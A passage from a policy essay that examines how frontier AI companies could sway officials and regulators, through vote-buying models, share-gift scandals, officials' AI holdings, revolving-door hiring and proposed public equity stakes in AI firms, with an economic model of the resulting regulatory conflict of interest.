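The scheme also fails if all five votes are necessary, because every vote in favor is then decisive and the company has to pay more than 50. A second interest group offering bribes for the opposite vote would also raise the price, but it may stay away if getting involved is expensive.

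The members must also trust the company. It expects to pay 5, but it would owe 33 if exactly three members voted in favor, and a member who doubts that it would pay has reason to vote against. Dal Bó assumes that a company which deals with many committees over the years will protect its reputation. In the paper's 2000 version, he adds that the company may be able to pay less if members overestimate its wealth or how much it has at stake. By that reasoning, a company that depends on frontier AI and has billions at risk could make an unusually believable offer.

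Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019), in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, found that the cheapest strategy in their model is to offer small bribes publicly to a large majority. Each member accepts because the proposal seems certain to pass anyway. Open voting makes a committee cheaper to capture in their model, whereas Dal Bó thinks it usually protects legislatures because constituents can punish a bad vote. Open voting lets both the briber and the voters see how a member voted, so its effect probably depends on how closely voters are watching, and few voters follow committee votes on AI.

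Nobody has documented a scheme like this in AI policy. Such a scheme also can't work for decisions that officials make without a vote, such as the June 2026 order.

### Three share scandals

Companies have been giving politicians shares for at least three centuries. In 1720 the South Sea Company wanted Parliament to let it take over a large part of Britain's national debt in exchange for its own stock. While the bill was pending, the company's cash book recorded the sale of £574,500 of stock to unnamed buyers. Parliament investigated after the share price collapsed, and *The Several Reports of the Committee of Secrecy* (House of Commons, 1721) concluded that the sales were fictitious. The company had owned at most £30,000 of stock at the time.

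The supposed buyers paid nothing and gave no security. The company paid them the difference if the price rose, and they lost nothing if it fell. Someone the company had recorded as buying stock for £20,000 would have received £10,000 when that stock was worth £30,000. Sir John Blunt, one of the directors, said that James Craggs, the postmaster general, had asked for £50,000 of stock for the Earl of Sunderland, a leading minister, or Sunderland's friends, and another £30,000 for himself or his own friends.

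Paul's *Politicians and Public Reaction to the South Sea Bubble* explains that the committee regarded this as bribery with a built-in commitment device. The company owed nothing if the bill failed and the price fell, so it didn't have to trust the politicians to pass the bill. But the politicians had to trust the company, because they owned no real shares and couldn't have sued for the money.

The House of Commons expelled John Aislabie, the chancellor of the exchequer. Sunderland was protected by Robert Walpole, who soon became the dominant politician of his time. Paul cautions that bribery was common in that period and that evidence of bribery didn't justify the many other accusations against the directors.

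In the Crédit Mobilier affair, American congressmen received real shares. Major stockholders in the Union Pacific, a railroad that Congress was subsidizing, had set up Crédit Mobilier as a construction company and awarded it very profitable contracts. Oakes Ames, a congressman and large shareholder, sold shares to colleagues at about half their market value and lent them the money to buy them, according to the encyclopedia article *Crédit Mobilier of America*. A member who borrowed $1,000 could therefore get shares worth $2,000 without spending any of his own money.

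HistoryNet recounts that Ames wrote to another investor that he had placed the stock "where it will produce most good for us". He also complained that it was hard to get members to study the law unless they had an interest in doing so. He seems to have expected that owning the shares would persuade his colleagues, so he would not have to ask for particular votes.

The New York Sun exposed the sales in 1872. An investigative committee recommended that the House expel Ames and one other member, James Brooks, but proposed no penalty for the others, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The House censured the two men instead of expelling them (Colfax Avenue, 2017). Ames never accepted that he had done anything wrong, according to American Heritage's *Ultimate Congressional Scandal*.

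In Japan's Recruit scandal, the information company Recruit allegedly sold unlisted shares in its real estate subsidiary, Recruit Cosmos, to selected politicians and executives in 1984. Two years later the shares were trading at about four times what the buyers had paid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Premier's Secretary Tied to Stock Scandal*. Many buyers had received interest-free loans, the Los Angeles Times' *Executive Resigns as Japan Stock Scandal Spreads* reported. Someone who borrowed 10 million yen to buy shares could sell them for about 40 million, repay the loan and keep about 30 million.

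Recruit's founder, Hiromasa Ezoe, distributed the shares either to get specific favors or to build personal relations, according to The Japan Times' *Recruit trials finally come to end* (2003). Courts found at least one exchange, in which NTT chairman Hisashi Shinto illegally accepted 10,000 shares and made the telephone company's services available to Recruit, the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Executive Is Sentenced in Japan’s Recruit Scandal* reported. Prime Minister Noboru Takeshita resigned, but prosecutors never charged him.

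By March 2003, 11 of the 12 defendants had final convictions, and Ezoe could still appeal his. Japan Today's *Where is the justice* argues in his defense that the share transfers were legal and that his interrogators abused him. Selling unlisted shares could be legal, but it was a crime if the shares were payment for an official favor, so prosecutors had to prove what each sale was for.

Paul points out that if the 1720 scheme had succeeded, nobody would have held an inquiry, and the bribes would have stayed secret. The lack of a known scandal is therefore weak evidence that no company is bribing officials in the same way today.

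### Legislators who own shares in their donors

Politicians can also buy a company's shares themselves at the market price. *The role of stock ownership by US Members of Congress* (Tahoun, 2014) examines whether such shares help maintain informal deals between legislators and companies. A legislator who owns shares in a company can lose money if she harms it, which gives the company more reason to trust her and keep supporting her.

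The data cover members' holdings in 642 companies from 2004 to 2007. Members owned about 33% more in companies that gave to their campaigns than in companies that didn't, after Tahoun allowed for familiarity and distance. Companies whose donations were more closely linked to members' ownership also won more government contracts. After members sold their shares, the companies stopped donating and lost future contracts.

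These are correlations. A member might buy shares in a company and attract its donations because she admires it, and she might sell after a falling-out that would have ended the relationship anyway. The link between shares and donations was weaker when the member sat on a committee that oversaw the company, which favors Tahoun's explanation. Members and companies can build trust through repeated dealings in such committees, so they need shares less. But Tahoun doesn't consider any single test conclusive, and the tests concern government contracts rather than restrictions.

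### AI investments held by officials

No public evidence shows a frontier AI company offering an official shares, a job or money in return for a decision. However, several officials have held or traded AI investments while they or their departments were making decisions about AI.

David Sacks helped shape the December 2025 order against state AI laws while he was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He and his investment firm, Craft Ventures, held more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to WNCW's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). The White House had given him ethics waivers, which let an official work on matters that affect his own investments. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers" and said they lacked objective analysis.

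Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. He had sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, three of the companies with the most to gain from federal policy on frontier models. But many smaller technology companies would also benefit from fewer state laws. He had argued for the order several times before Trump signed it. His holdings gave him an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't show he would have given different advice without them.

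Emil Michael became the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering in May 2025, and his job includes managing its dealings with AI companies. According to IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*, in March 2025 he disclosed an xAI stake worth $500,000 to $1 million, and he sold it on January 9, 2026 for between $5 million and $25 million. The article's headline figure is $24 million, but the true amount could be far lower.

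The Pentagon made two agreements involving xAI while he owned the stake. In July 2025 it chose Grok as one of four commercial AI tools for the military, and on December 22 it agreed to put xAI's models on its internal AI platform. Four days before the second agreement, the Office of Government Ethics issued a certificate stating that he would sell his stake.

Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, said no decent ethics lawyer would let a defense official keep AI stock while working on AI. A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said Michael had complied fully with all ethics laws and any claim otherwise was false. Michael acquired the stake before he took office, and investors were bidding up AI developers in general in those months, so the gain may not have come from anything the Pentagon did. He also sold the stake before Trump told federal agencies in February to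 drop Anthropic, a competitor of xAI.

The largest volume of trading took place in an account in Trump's name. It made 3,642 trades in the first three months of 2026, according to Roytburg (2026), in *How Trump’s ‘unusual’ brokerage account traded around his own market-moving decisions*. A letter from Democratic senators, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), puts the number at 3,555 and lists purchases that preceded favorable government decisions:

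- On January 6 the account bought up to $1 million of Nvidia shares and up to $100,000 of AMD shares. A week later the administration made it easier to sell some of both companies' AI chips to China.
- On January 21 it bought tens of thousands of dollars of Microsoft shares. The Defense Department announced a $170 million Air Force cloud contract for Microsoft the next day.
- On February 10 it bought at least $1 million of Nvidia shares, on the day that Vice President JD Vance announced approval for the sale of 41,000 more Nvidia chips to a project in Armenia.

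The senators wrote that the timing raised questions about whether Trump was using inside knowledge or his official powers for personal gain. The Trump Organization told Roytburg that outside financial institutions have sole authority over the trades and carry them out through automated systems, with no input from Trump or his family. A White House spokesman said that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and that there are no conflicts of interest. Eric Trump said that a blind trust holds the family's assets in broad market indexes. The spokesman's claim that the children manage the assets is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that outside institutions have sole authority over the trades. The spokesman referred questions about this to the Trump Organization.

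The senators' list is weak evidence that anyone used inside knowledge. An account that makes about 60 trades a day will often buy shares shortly before good news by chance, and the list leaves out trades that don't fit that pattern. On February 10, for example, the account sold between $5 million and $25 million of shares in each of Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, just after news leaked of a planned tariff exemption that would help Microsoft and Amazon. A fair test would compare every trade with every relevant decision.

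Trump may have a conflict of interest even if he chose none of the trades, because his decisions can change the value of what the account owns. But the companies on the senators' list did not give him the shares, and nothing in the letter shows that any of them asked for a decision in return. The account could not have bought OpenAI or Anthropic shares on the stock market, because neither company was listed yet.

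### How officials treat their future employers

The best evidence that officials favor possible employers comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) analyzes more than a million patent applications. Many examiners leave after a few years for better-paid jobs at the law firms that file applications. The office assigns applications within each specialty roughly at random, so examiners can't choose easy applications from a favorite firm.

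Patent examiners who later joined a law firm had granted it 12.6% to 17.6% more patents. These patents were also of lower quality, with 21% to 27% fewer citations in later patents. Examiners might have favored a firm for other reasons, such as respect for its lawyers, but other findings suggest that jobs were a motive. Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, and to firms near the university they had attended, where they were more likely to look for work. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring.

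The neighboring firms never hired the examiner and probably never promised anything, so the hope of a job was apparently enough to influence the examiner, as in the earlier example of an official who acts without an offer. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that their results don't imply explicit agreements. They also warn against concluding that the government should restrict examiners' later employment, since restrictions could discourage talented people from joining the patent office.

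By contrast, more bank regulators left for the private sector in periods and states with many severe enforcement actions, such as orders to stop a practice. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found this in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, using data on about 34,000 careers from a professional networking site. They reasoned that if regulators traded leniency for jobs, fewer of them would move to banks when enforcement was strict.

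Lucca and colleagues suggest a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which regulators learn skills on the job that banks will later pay for. Strict and complicated rules make those skills more valuable, so a regulator who wants a good job later may prefer more regulation. This would also distort regulation, since the public could end up with rules that are more complicated than necessary. But the data cover total movements rather than individual decisions, and Lucca and colleagues acknowledge that some regulators could still be doing favors for particular banks. Another possible explanation is that banks under pressure from regulators need more people who understand those regulators.

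According to *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, financial companies' share prices rose by an average of 0.6% relative to the industry when they announced that they had hired a former regulator as an executive. That would add $300 million to the value of a $50 billion company, far more than the executive's salary. Investors may have expected better treatment from the agency, or they may have valued the former regulator's expertise.

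Both accounts could be right, because officials do different kinds of work. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) makes a similar point about research on several agencies. A patent examiner can please one firm by approving its weak application without losing any skill that another employer would pay for, while a bank examiner who masters a difficult rule gains knowledge that any bank would pay for.

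Government staff who test AI models probably resemble the bank examiners, since stricter testing would increase demand for people who know how to do it. An official who decides whether one company may release one model is more like the patent examiner. Nobody has yet measured either effect in AI policy.

### Officials who moved to AI companies

AI companies have hired many former Biden administration officials. The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) counted 98 former senior officials in the AI industry by August 3, 2026. Nine days later the group, which campaigns against such hiring, put the number at over 100. OpenAI had hired 22 of them, Anthropic 14 and Meta 9, according to the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026).

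The count includes chip makers, defense contractors, consultancies and investment firms, so it covers much more than the developers of frontier models. It also lacks a comparison with other industries. Most of these officials would have needed new jobs when the Biden administration ended in January 2025. The Revolving Door Project acknowledges that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed out some who had hoped to stay, but argues that they could have found work outside AI.

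Former officials can't change a restriction, but they know how agencies work and some may return to government. Sasha Baker, for example, worked at the Defense Department and the National Security Council and now works on national security policy at OpenAI. The Revolving Door Project wants a future Democratic administration to keep such people out of senior posts, especially in AI policy and procurement. Its lists show where people went to work, but not what they decided in office or why.

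People can also move in the other direction, from groups with industry donors into government. Jason Matheny, an adviser in the Biden White House, recruited Ben Buchanan in 2021 from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded. Almost all of the center's money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Moskovitz was also a major early investor in Anthropic. Buchanan then helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

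Senator Ted Cruz alleged in 2024 that large AI companies were using such appointments to influence policy from the inside. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every legal and ethics rule, had answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff, and had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. The government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary, so the foundation was not paying for his White House work. The Washington Examiner itself notes that donors often support people who already agree with them. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

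OpenAI has also recruited people who worked on AI policy under Trump. Dean Ball advised the White House in 2025, helped draft its AI Action Plan, and joined OpenAI in July 2026, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). Ball had said in a 2025 paper that he preferred private governance of AI, so OpenAI may have hired him because it liked views he already held. In February, Anthropic appointed as a director Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term. The former British prime minister Rishi Sunak advises the company.

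Paul Christiano's appointment to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, which oversees the company's business, is more delicate because he has not fully left government. He joined the board in September 2026 and remains a senior technical adviser in the Commerce Department, but will take no part in government work related to OpenAI, including evaluations of its models. He had led AI safety work at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, and designed tests of the leading companies' systems. Financial News reported suspicions that companies recruit people like Christiano and Ball to influence regulation, and quoted no reply from either.

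The recusal does not obviously cover work on OpenAI's competitors or general testing standards that would also apply to OpenAI. However, a safety researcher on the board may make OpenAI more cautious, and Christiano has given up a similar role before, leaving the body that oversees Anthropic when he joined the government in 2024. The OpenAI post has not made him more reassuring in public, either. In November, two months after his appointment, he told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported.

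## Shares and dividends offered to the state and the public

Just as owning shares in a company can influence an official, state-owned shares could influence everyone responsible for the state's budget, without anyone having to break an ethics rule. In 2026 OpenAI, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders each proposed giving the American public an equity stake in AI companies. An equity stake is part ownership of a company, so its value rises and falls with the company's. Most versions would put the shares in a public wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds assets such as shares and may pay citizens a dividend.

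### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI's Sam Altman first suggested a donation of shares to the Trump administration in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable. In April 2026, the company published a broader version in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a policy paper whose ideas it described online as "intentionally early and exploratory". The paper proposes a fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no shares. The fund could buy a range of long-term assets and pay the returns to citizens. The paper left companies and policymakers to work out who would supply the first assets.

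Trump confirmed in early June that his administration was talking to AI companies about stakes in them. He described plans in which "pieces could be given to the American public" (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Fortune (2026) quoted him predicting that "the public will become very rich" and that giving something back would "make it very popular". By "it" he seems to have meant AI, and becoming more popular would be a good reason for an unpopular industry to agree.

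Sanders published a bill on June 18 that went much further. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock to a sovereign wealth fund, on AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them, so that the fund received shares only in the AI part. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares. A summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, puts the fund's value at $7 trillion and proposes an annual payout of 5%, or more than $1,000 for each American. According to Fortune (2026), Altman had told Sanders earlier that month that he too wanted the public to own part of the AI companies but couldn't support 50%.

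The payout would be hard to finance. The fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, but admitted that many AI companies make no profit. At its November valuation of about $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would have to pay all its shareholders a total of $75 billion a year for the fund, which would own half the company, to receive 5% of the value of its stake. Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter was less than $1 billion.

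On July 2 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of the company. That stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's last valuation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* described the talks as very preliminary and said that OpenAI wanted other developers to give similar stakes. Tom's Hardware reported that none of them had indicated they would. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). On July 6 Trump again hinted at a public "contribution" from the industry but offered few details, according to *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation* (Chow, 2026).

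Anthropic has put more emphasis on taxes. In a June essay, Amodei wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, governments might need a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He wrote that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could fund it. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) presented this as a call to tax AI companies. Anthropic (2026) took a more cautious formal position in a policy framework published the same month. It listed such taxes as options if unemployment exceeds its historical peaks, but said it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case.

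The framework also overlaps with OpenAI's plan. It recommends investment accounts for all Americans, starting now, and suggests funding them partly with shares in AI companies. It lists public wealth funds among the later options.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Would Congress have to act? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public wealth fund (April) | Undecided | Yes, to create a federal fund | A policy idea |
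| Trump's public partnership (June) | AI companies, in shares | Probably | No detailed plan published |
| Sanders's bill (June) | Larger AI companies, with 50% of their stock | Yes | Not passed; lapses when this Congress ends in January |
| OpenAI's 5% stake (July) | OpenAI and any rivals that join | Probably | No agreement announced |
| Anthropic's tax-funded payments (June) | AI companies or people with capital gains | Yes | Options for a future with very high unemployment |

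Sanders can reintroduce his bill in the new Congress, but Trump could veto it. The voluntary plans may need legislation too. The government bought its 2025 stake in the chip maker Intel with money from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidized chip making, but Axios noted that a deal with AI developers would probably need a new act of Congress. Even if an agency could accept a gift of shares, the Constitution requires Congress to approve any payment from the Treasury, including a dividend to citizens.

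OpenAI has considered putting the shares in "Trump accounts", the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, instead of in a new fund. The law allows these accounts to hold only funds that track a broad index of American shares, so OpenAI would have to sell the stock and donate the cash, or persuade Congress to change the rules.

### How a stake changes the regulator's choice

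Suppose a restriction would bring the public a benefit B, such as a lower risk of accidents, and would lower the company's value by D. A state that owns a share s of the company loses s × D. A regulator who cares about the public and the state's finances, and ignores private shareholders, will adopt the restriction only if

B > s × D

If a rule cut OpenAI's $852 billion valuation by 20%, shareholders would lose $170.4 billion. A state without shares would adopt the rule for any public benefit above zero. A state with a 5% stake would lose about $8.5 billion, so it would reject the rule if the public benefit were $5 billion. At Sanders's figure of 50%, the state would lose $85.2 billion and would reject the rule even if it were worth $50 billion to the public.

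Most regulators also give private losses some weight, which makes the state's stake less important. A regulator who counts every shareholder's losses equally as losses to society compares B with the full $170.4 billion, regardless of the state's share. A small stake might even improve the decisions of a regulator who would otherwise ignore the cost of her rules. The stake does the most harm when officials care much more about public money than private money and when B is invisible, like a disaster that doesn't happen.

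The government already has a financial interest in OpenAI through corporate tax. The federal rate is 21%, so the Treasury gets $21 of every $100 in taxable profit and the owners get $79. If all of OpenAI's value came from future taxable profits, a rule that cost the owners $170.4 billion would cost the Treasury about $45.3 billion, more than five times the loss on a 5% stake. The true figure is lower because OpenAI is losing money and can deduct past losses from later profits, but even half of $45.3 billion would be more than the loss on the shares. A 5% stake would therefore add to a conflict of interest that governments already have with the profitable companies they tax and regulate.

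The stake could still affect officials' decisions more than the tax does, because losses from a restriction would be easier to see. Nobody publishes an estimate of the tax that OpenAI would have paid in 2035 without a given rule. If OpenAI were listed and its shares fell on the day a regulator announced a restriction, newspapers could report within hours how many billions the public had lost, but the restriction's benefit would have no market price to compare with that loss.

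A stake also gives the government a reason to treat the company it partly owns more gently than that company's rivals. Suppose the government owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, and a rule applied only to OpenAI. If three quarters of the lost profit went to American rivals, the Treasury would collect tax on it from them, which would reduce its net loss from $45.3 billion to $11.3 billion. The stake would still lose the full $8.5 billion.

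OpenAI's plan to include every developer would remove that reason to favor OpenAI over its competitors, since the fund's other shares would gain value when OpenAI lost customers. However, it would give the government more to lose from an industry-wide rule. If the fund held 5% of both OpenAI and Anthropic, a general pause that cut the companies' value by 20% would cost it about $23.5 billion.

Once citizens expect a dividend, a politician who supports a restriction on AI companies has to explain why the payment will shrink. A 5% stake in OpenAI, worth $42.6 billion, is too small to have this effect. Divided among about 340 million Americans, it would provide a single payment of $125 each, or about $6 a year at a 5% annual payout. Sanders's fund would pay each person more than $1,000 a year, so a 20% fall in its value would cost a family of four more than $800 a year.

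Other versions could also matter to voters. In a Council on Foreign Relations podcast with Rebecca Patterson, a former investment strategist, Sebastian Mallaby estimated that a 5% stake in the 12 largest American companies involved in AI, including Apple, would be worth just under $20,000 for each citizen under 18. Patterson and Mallaby pointed out in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* that this would not compensate anyone for a ruined career. But parents would notice if the stake's value fell by a fifth.

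### Would the gift pay for itself?

Giving away 5% of OpenAI just to stop one rule would be a very bad deal, and lobbying costs the company far less. Giving up $42.6 billion to avoid a loss of $170.4 billion makes sense only if the gift lowers the probability of the rule by at least about 25 percentage points.

Giving away 5% of the company makes more sense as protection against Sanders's bill. Losing 50% would cost the owners $426 billion, so a one-in-ten chance of that is an expected loss of $42.6 billion, the same as the value of the 5% stake. Nobody knows whether the chance is that high, or whether the gift would lower it. A small donation might satisfy the public, or it might establish that the public is entitled to a share, so that only the percentage remains in dispute.

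Mallaby also thinks that OpenAI's finances are weaker than they look, and that investors would see a government stake as a sign that Washington will help the company win contracts and stay in business. If he is right, owners who gave up 5% could end up with more when OpenAI listed its shares. They would break even if the remaining 95% rose in value by about 5.3%, which is not a lot for a company that investors are unsure about.

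The timing has also made people suspicious. Tom's Hardware noted that news of the offer came days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6, and an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favor with the administration. But Altman had been making the proposal since 2025, long before the delay, so the delay can't have prompted the idea, though it may have made the talks more urgent.

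### A fair share, or a reason to be lenient

Supporters of public ownership start by asking who should get rich from AI. Sanders argues that companies built their models from the collective knowledge of humanity, so humanity should own part of the result. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues more practically that if machines do more of the work, income will go to whoever owns them, and people who live on wages will fall behind unless they become owners too. A regulator's conflict of interest might be acceptable if public ownership prevents that.

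Sanders also sees shares as a means of control. His op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, called for voting shares and equal representation on company boards. A commission with half the votes could object to a dangerous model from inside the company, without waiting for a regulator. On this view, a large stake is safer than a small one, because 5% would give the government a reason to want the company to succeed but almost no power over what it does. LPE Project, a publication on law and political economy, likewise supports a tax paid in stock because it would build public power, and warns that the alternative may be "corrupt backroom deals".

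This works only if the commissioners want to use their votes for safety. The bill would require them to promote both public safety and financial solvency, and to pay a dividend that depends on the companies' profits. Sanders evidently doesn't think ownership should make the state lenient, since in September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. If both bills passed, the state would take half of the AI companies and then outlaw the products that justify much of their price. Later commissioners might be less willing to do that once voters are used to receiving $1,000 a year.

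The bill's fund would own half of every AI company, so it would bear half of any fall in their value. According to the bill's summary, if AI companies lost value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". That is true only in the sense that the government would not have paid for the shares.

Axios observed that a stake in OpenAI would give the government a vested interest when it decided whether to limit one of the company's models. *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) argued that Sanders's plan would give the government incentives to make sure that AI companies never fail. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations, who tracks federal stakes in companies, has described a stake in OpenAI as closer to political insurance than to industrial policy. He thinks public investment makes most sense where private investors won't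 supply enough money, which is not a problem for OpenAI.

Many of these critics would prefer a tax. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, wrote "JUST. TAX. THEM." A tax wouldn't tie the government to one company, but the government would still benefit from the industry's profits. If Congress paid for a basic income with a tax on AI, a pause in AI development would threaten that income just as it would threaten a dividend. American states that rely on payments from tobacco companies similarly lose money when cigarette sales fall. But if AI profits fell, Congress could pay for the same program from other sources, whereas a fund full of AI shares would have nothing else to sell.

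### Intel and General Motors

In August 2025 the US government took a 9.9% stake in Intel in exchange for about $8.9 billion in grants, mostly from the CHIPS Act. The government became Intel's largest shareholder but took no seat on the board. By July 2026 the shares had risen nearly 400%.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then helped Intel look for customers. Mallaby, citing the *New York Times*, said that Lutnick had called technology leaders including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook and asked them to consider Intel the next time they needed chips. Lutnick controls export licences, so his requests are hard to ignore. This is the best evidence that a government can favor a company in which it holds a minority stake, and Intel's competitors have good reason to complain.

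The Intel stake is weaker evidence about restrictions. The US government wanted a strong American chip maker before it owned any of Intel, and the Biden administration had promised the company billions of dollars without asking for shares. Lutnick might have made the same calls if the government had owned no shares. The rise in Intel's share price proves little because chip stocks rose generally, although Mallaby noted that Intel easily beat the sector's main index. No agency is known to have relaxed a rule to protect the stake.

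The department that manages a federal stake in an AI company might also regulate that company. Hillman's tracker lists 30 federal stakes announced since January 2025, worth $26.7 billion, and the Commerce Department made 17 of the deals. In June 2026, the department also ordered Anthropic to withdraw its models. If it managed a stake in OpenAI, the commerce secretary would be responsible for both the investment and any decision to stop an OpenAI release.

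General Motors is a better example of how state ownership might affect safety regulation, because the US government owned about 60% of the company after its bankruptcy in 2009. In 2010 federal safety officials considered investigating GM cars whose airbags had failed to open, but decided not to. The airbags had failed because of a faulty ignition switch, which killed more than 100 people. Regulators fined GM $35 million, the maximum allowed, in 2014, a few months after the Treasury sold its last shares.

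The agency had also declined to investigate in 2007, when the government owned no shares. Congressional investigators found that officials had failed to connect the evidence both times. The agency's ignorance explains the later refusal at least as well as the government's shareholding does.

### How regulators treat publicly owned utilities

David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro studied far more decisions in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016). Private companies own some power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States, while cities or other public bodies own others, and the same environmental laws apply to both. The researchers compared how often each group broke the rules and how regulators responded. They used records for more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act, and more than 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act.

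Public facilities broke the rules more often, and regulators punished them less:

- Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely to violate the Clean Air Act, and 20% more likely to commit a serious violation.
- When they did violate it, they were 20% less likely than private facilities to receive a fine, though only 1% less likely to receive some kind of penalty.
- Public water utilities had 14% more health violations. Violators were 3% less likely to face formal enforcement.

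These are average differences, adjusted for other characteristics such as size. Public and private facilities may still differ in ways the records don't capture. For example, a town may own its water system because no company wanted it. The gap in fines is the most relevant result for AI because it concerns how regulators responded to violations.

However, the study doesn't test the s × D model directly. State agencies do most of the enforcement, while the owners are usually local governments, so the regulator had no shares to protect. Konisky and Teodoro suggest instead that a fine on a city takes money from its taxpayers and may not change anyone's behavior. They also suggest that a mayor can complain to state politicians, and has more reason to do so than to raise water bills to pay for repairs.

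A 5% public stake in OpenAI would give regulators little reason to be lenient. OpenAI would still be a private company whose managers answered mainly to private investors, and regulators could fine it without taking much from the public. If leniency were proportional to ownership, which nobody has shown, a 5% stake would lower the chance of a fine by 1%, compared with 20% for full public ownership. Sanders's plan would make AI companies much more like publicly owned utilities, with officials on their boards who could call the regulator themselves.

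### Alaska's oil dividend

Voters can strongly defend a dividend, as they have in Alaska. The state set up its Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of its oil income, and the fund began paying residents in 1982. It now holds over $89 billion, according to the summary of Sanders's bill. In 2025 it paid each resident $1,000.

In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of Alaskans rejected a plan to spend some of the Alaska Permanent Fund's earnings on state government. Governor Bill Walker cut the fund's dividend to residents by about half in 2016 to help close a budget gap. Two years later, Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore larger payments.

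Voters have not defended the oil companies as strongly. The legislature raised the tax on oil production in 2007, while residents were receiving dividends. It lowered the tax in 2013, and voters narrowly kept the lower rate the next year. Alaska depends on the industry for jobs and much of its budget, so it would have reasons to treat oil producers well even without a dividend. Nobody has separated the effect of this dependence from that of the dividend.

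The fund's design helps explain why the dividend doesn't lead Alaskans to protect oil companies. The fund invests in shares, bonds and property around the world, so a rule that hurts Alaskan oil fields barely changes next year's payment. OpenAI's April paper also suggested diversified investments. A fund that held only AI shares and could not sell them, as in Sanders's bill, would make citizens' payments depend directly on how the government regulated AI. The later discussion of safeguards covers how a fund might avoid this.

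### Whether anyone can rely on the promise

So far the model has assumed that the state receives its share. Suppose releasing a powerful AI system would bring its developer $100 billion and expose the public to risks that are worth $30 billion to avoid. If the developer paid the public $50 billion, both would be better off than under a ban. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain freely and enforce their agreements will find deals like this.

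Daron Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) explains why governments often can't make binding bargains over political power. Courts can use the power of the state to enforce private bargains, but no higher authority can enforce a bargain over that power itself. Whoever holds power later can break the agreement. The other side knows this in advance, so the two may give up a deal that would have benefited both.

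The AI bargain has the same commitment problem as promising an official a job. If the government allows the release first, the developer gains $50 billion by refusing to pay. It may not need to refuse openly, since with $100 billion more than before it can hire lobbyists to get the payment reduced. If the developer pays first, the government can still ban the model, or a new Congress can ask for another $50 billion. OpenAI would face that risk after giving away 5%.

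*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to arrange such a promise early. It proposes that AI developers sign a binding commitment to give away part of any extraordinarily large future profits, measured against world economic output. In one illustrative schedule, a company would give away nothing from annual profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%.

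If the world produced $120 trillion a year, a company with a profit of $100 billion would owe nothing. One with $2.4 trillion, far more than any company has ever earned, would owe about $251 billion. Signing would cost little today because such profits are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues count this as an advantage because a company is more willing to give up a fortune before it knows it will earn one.

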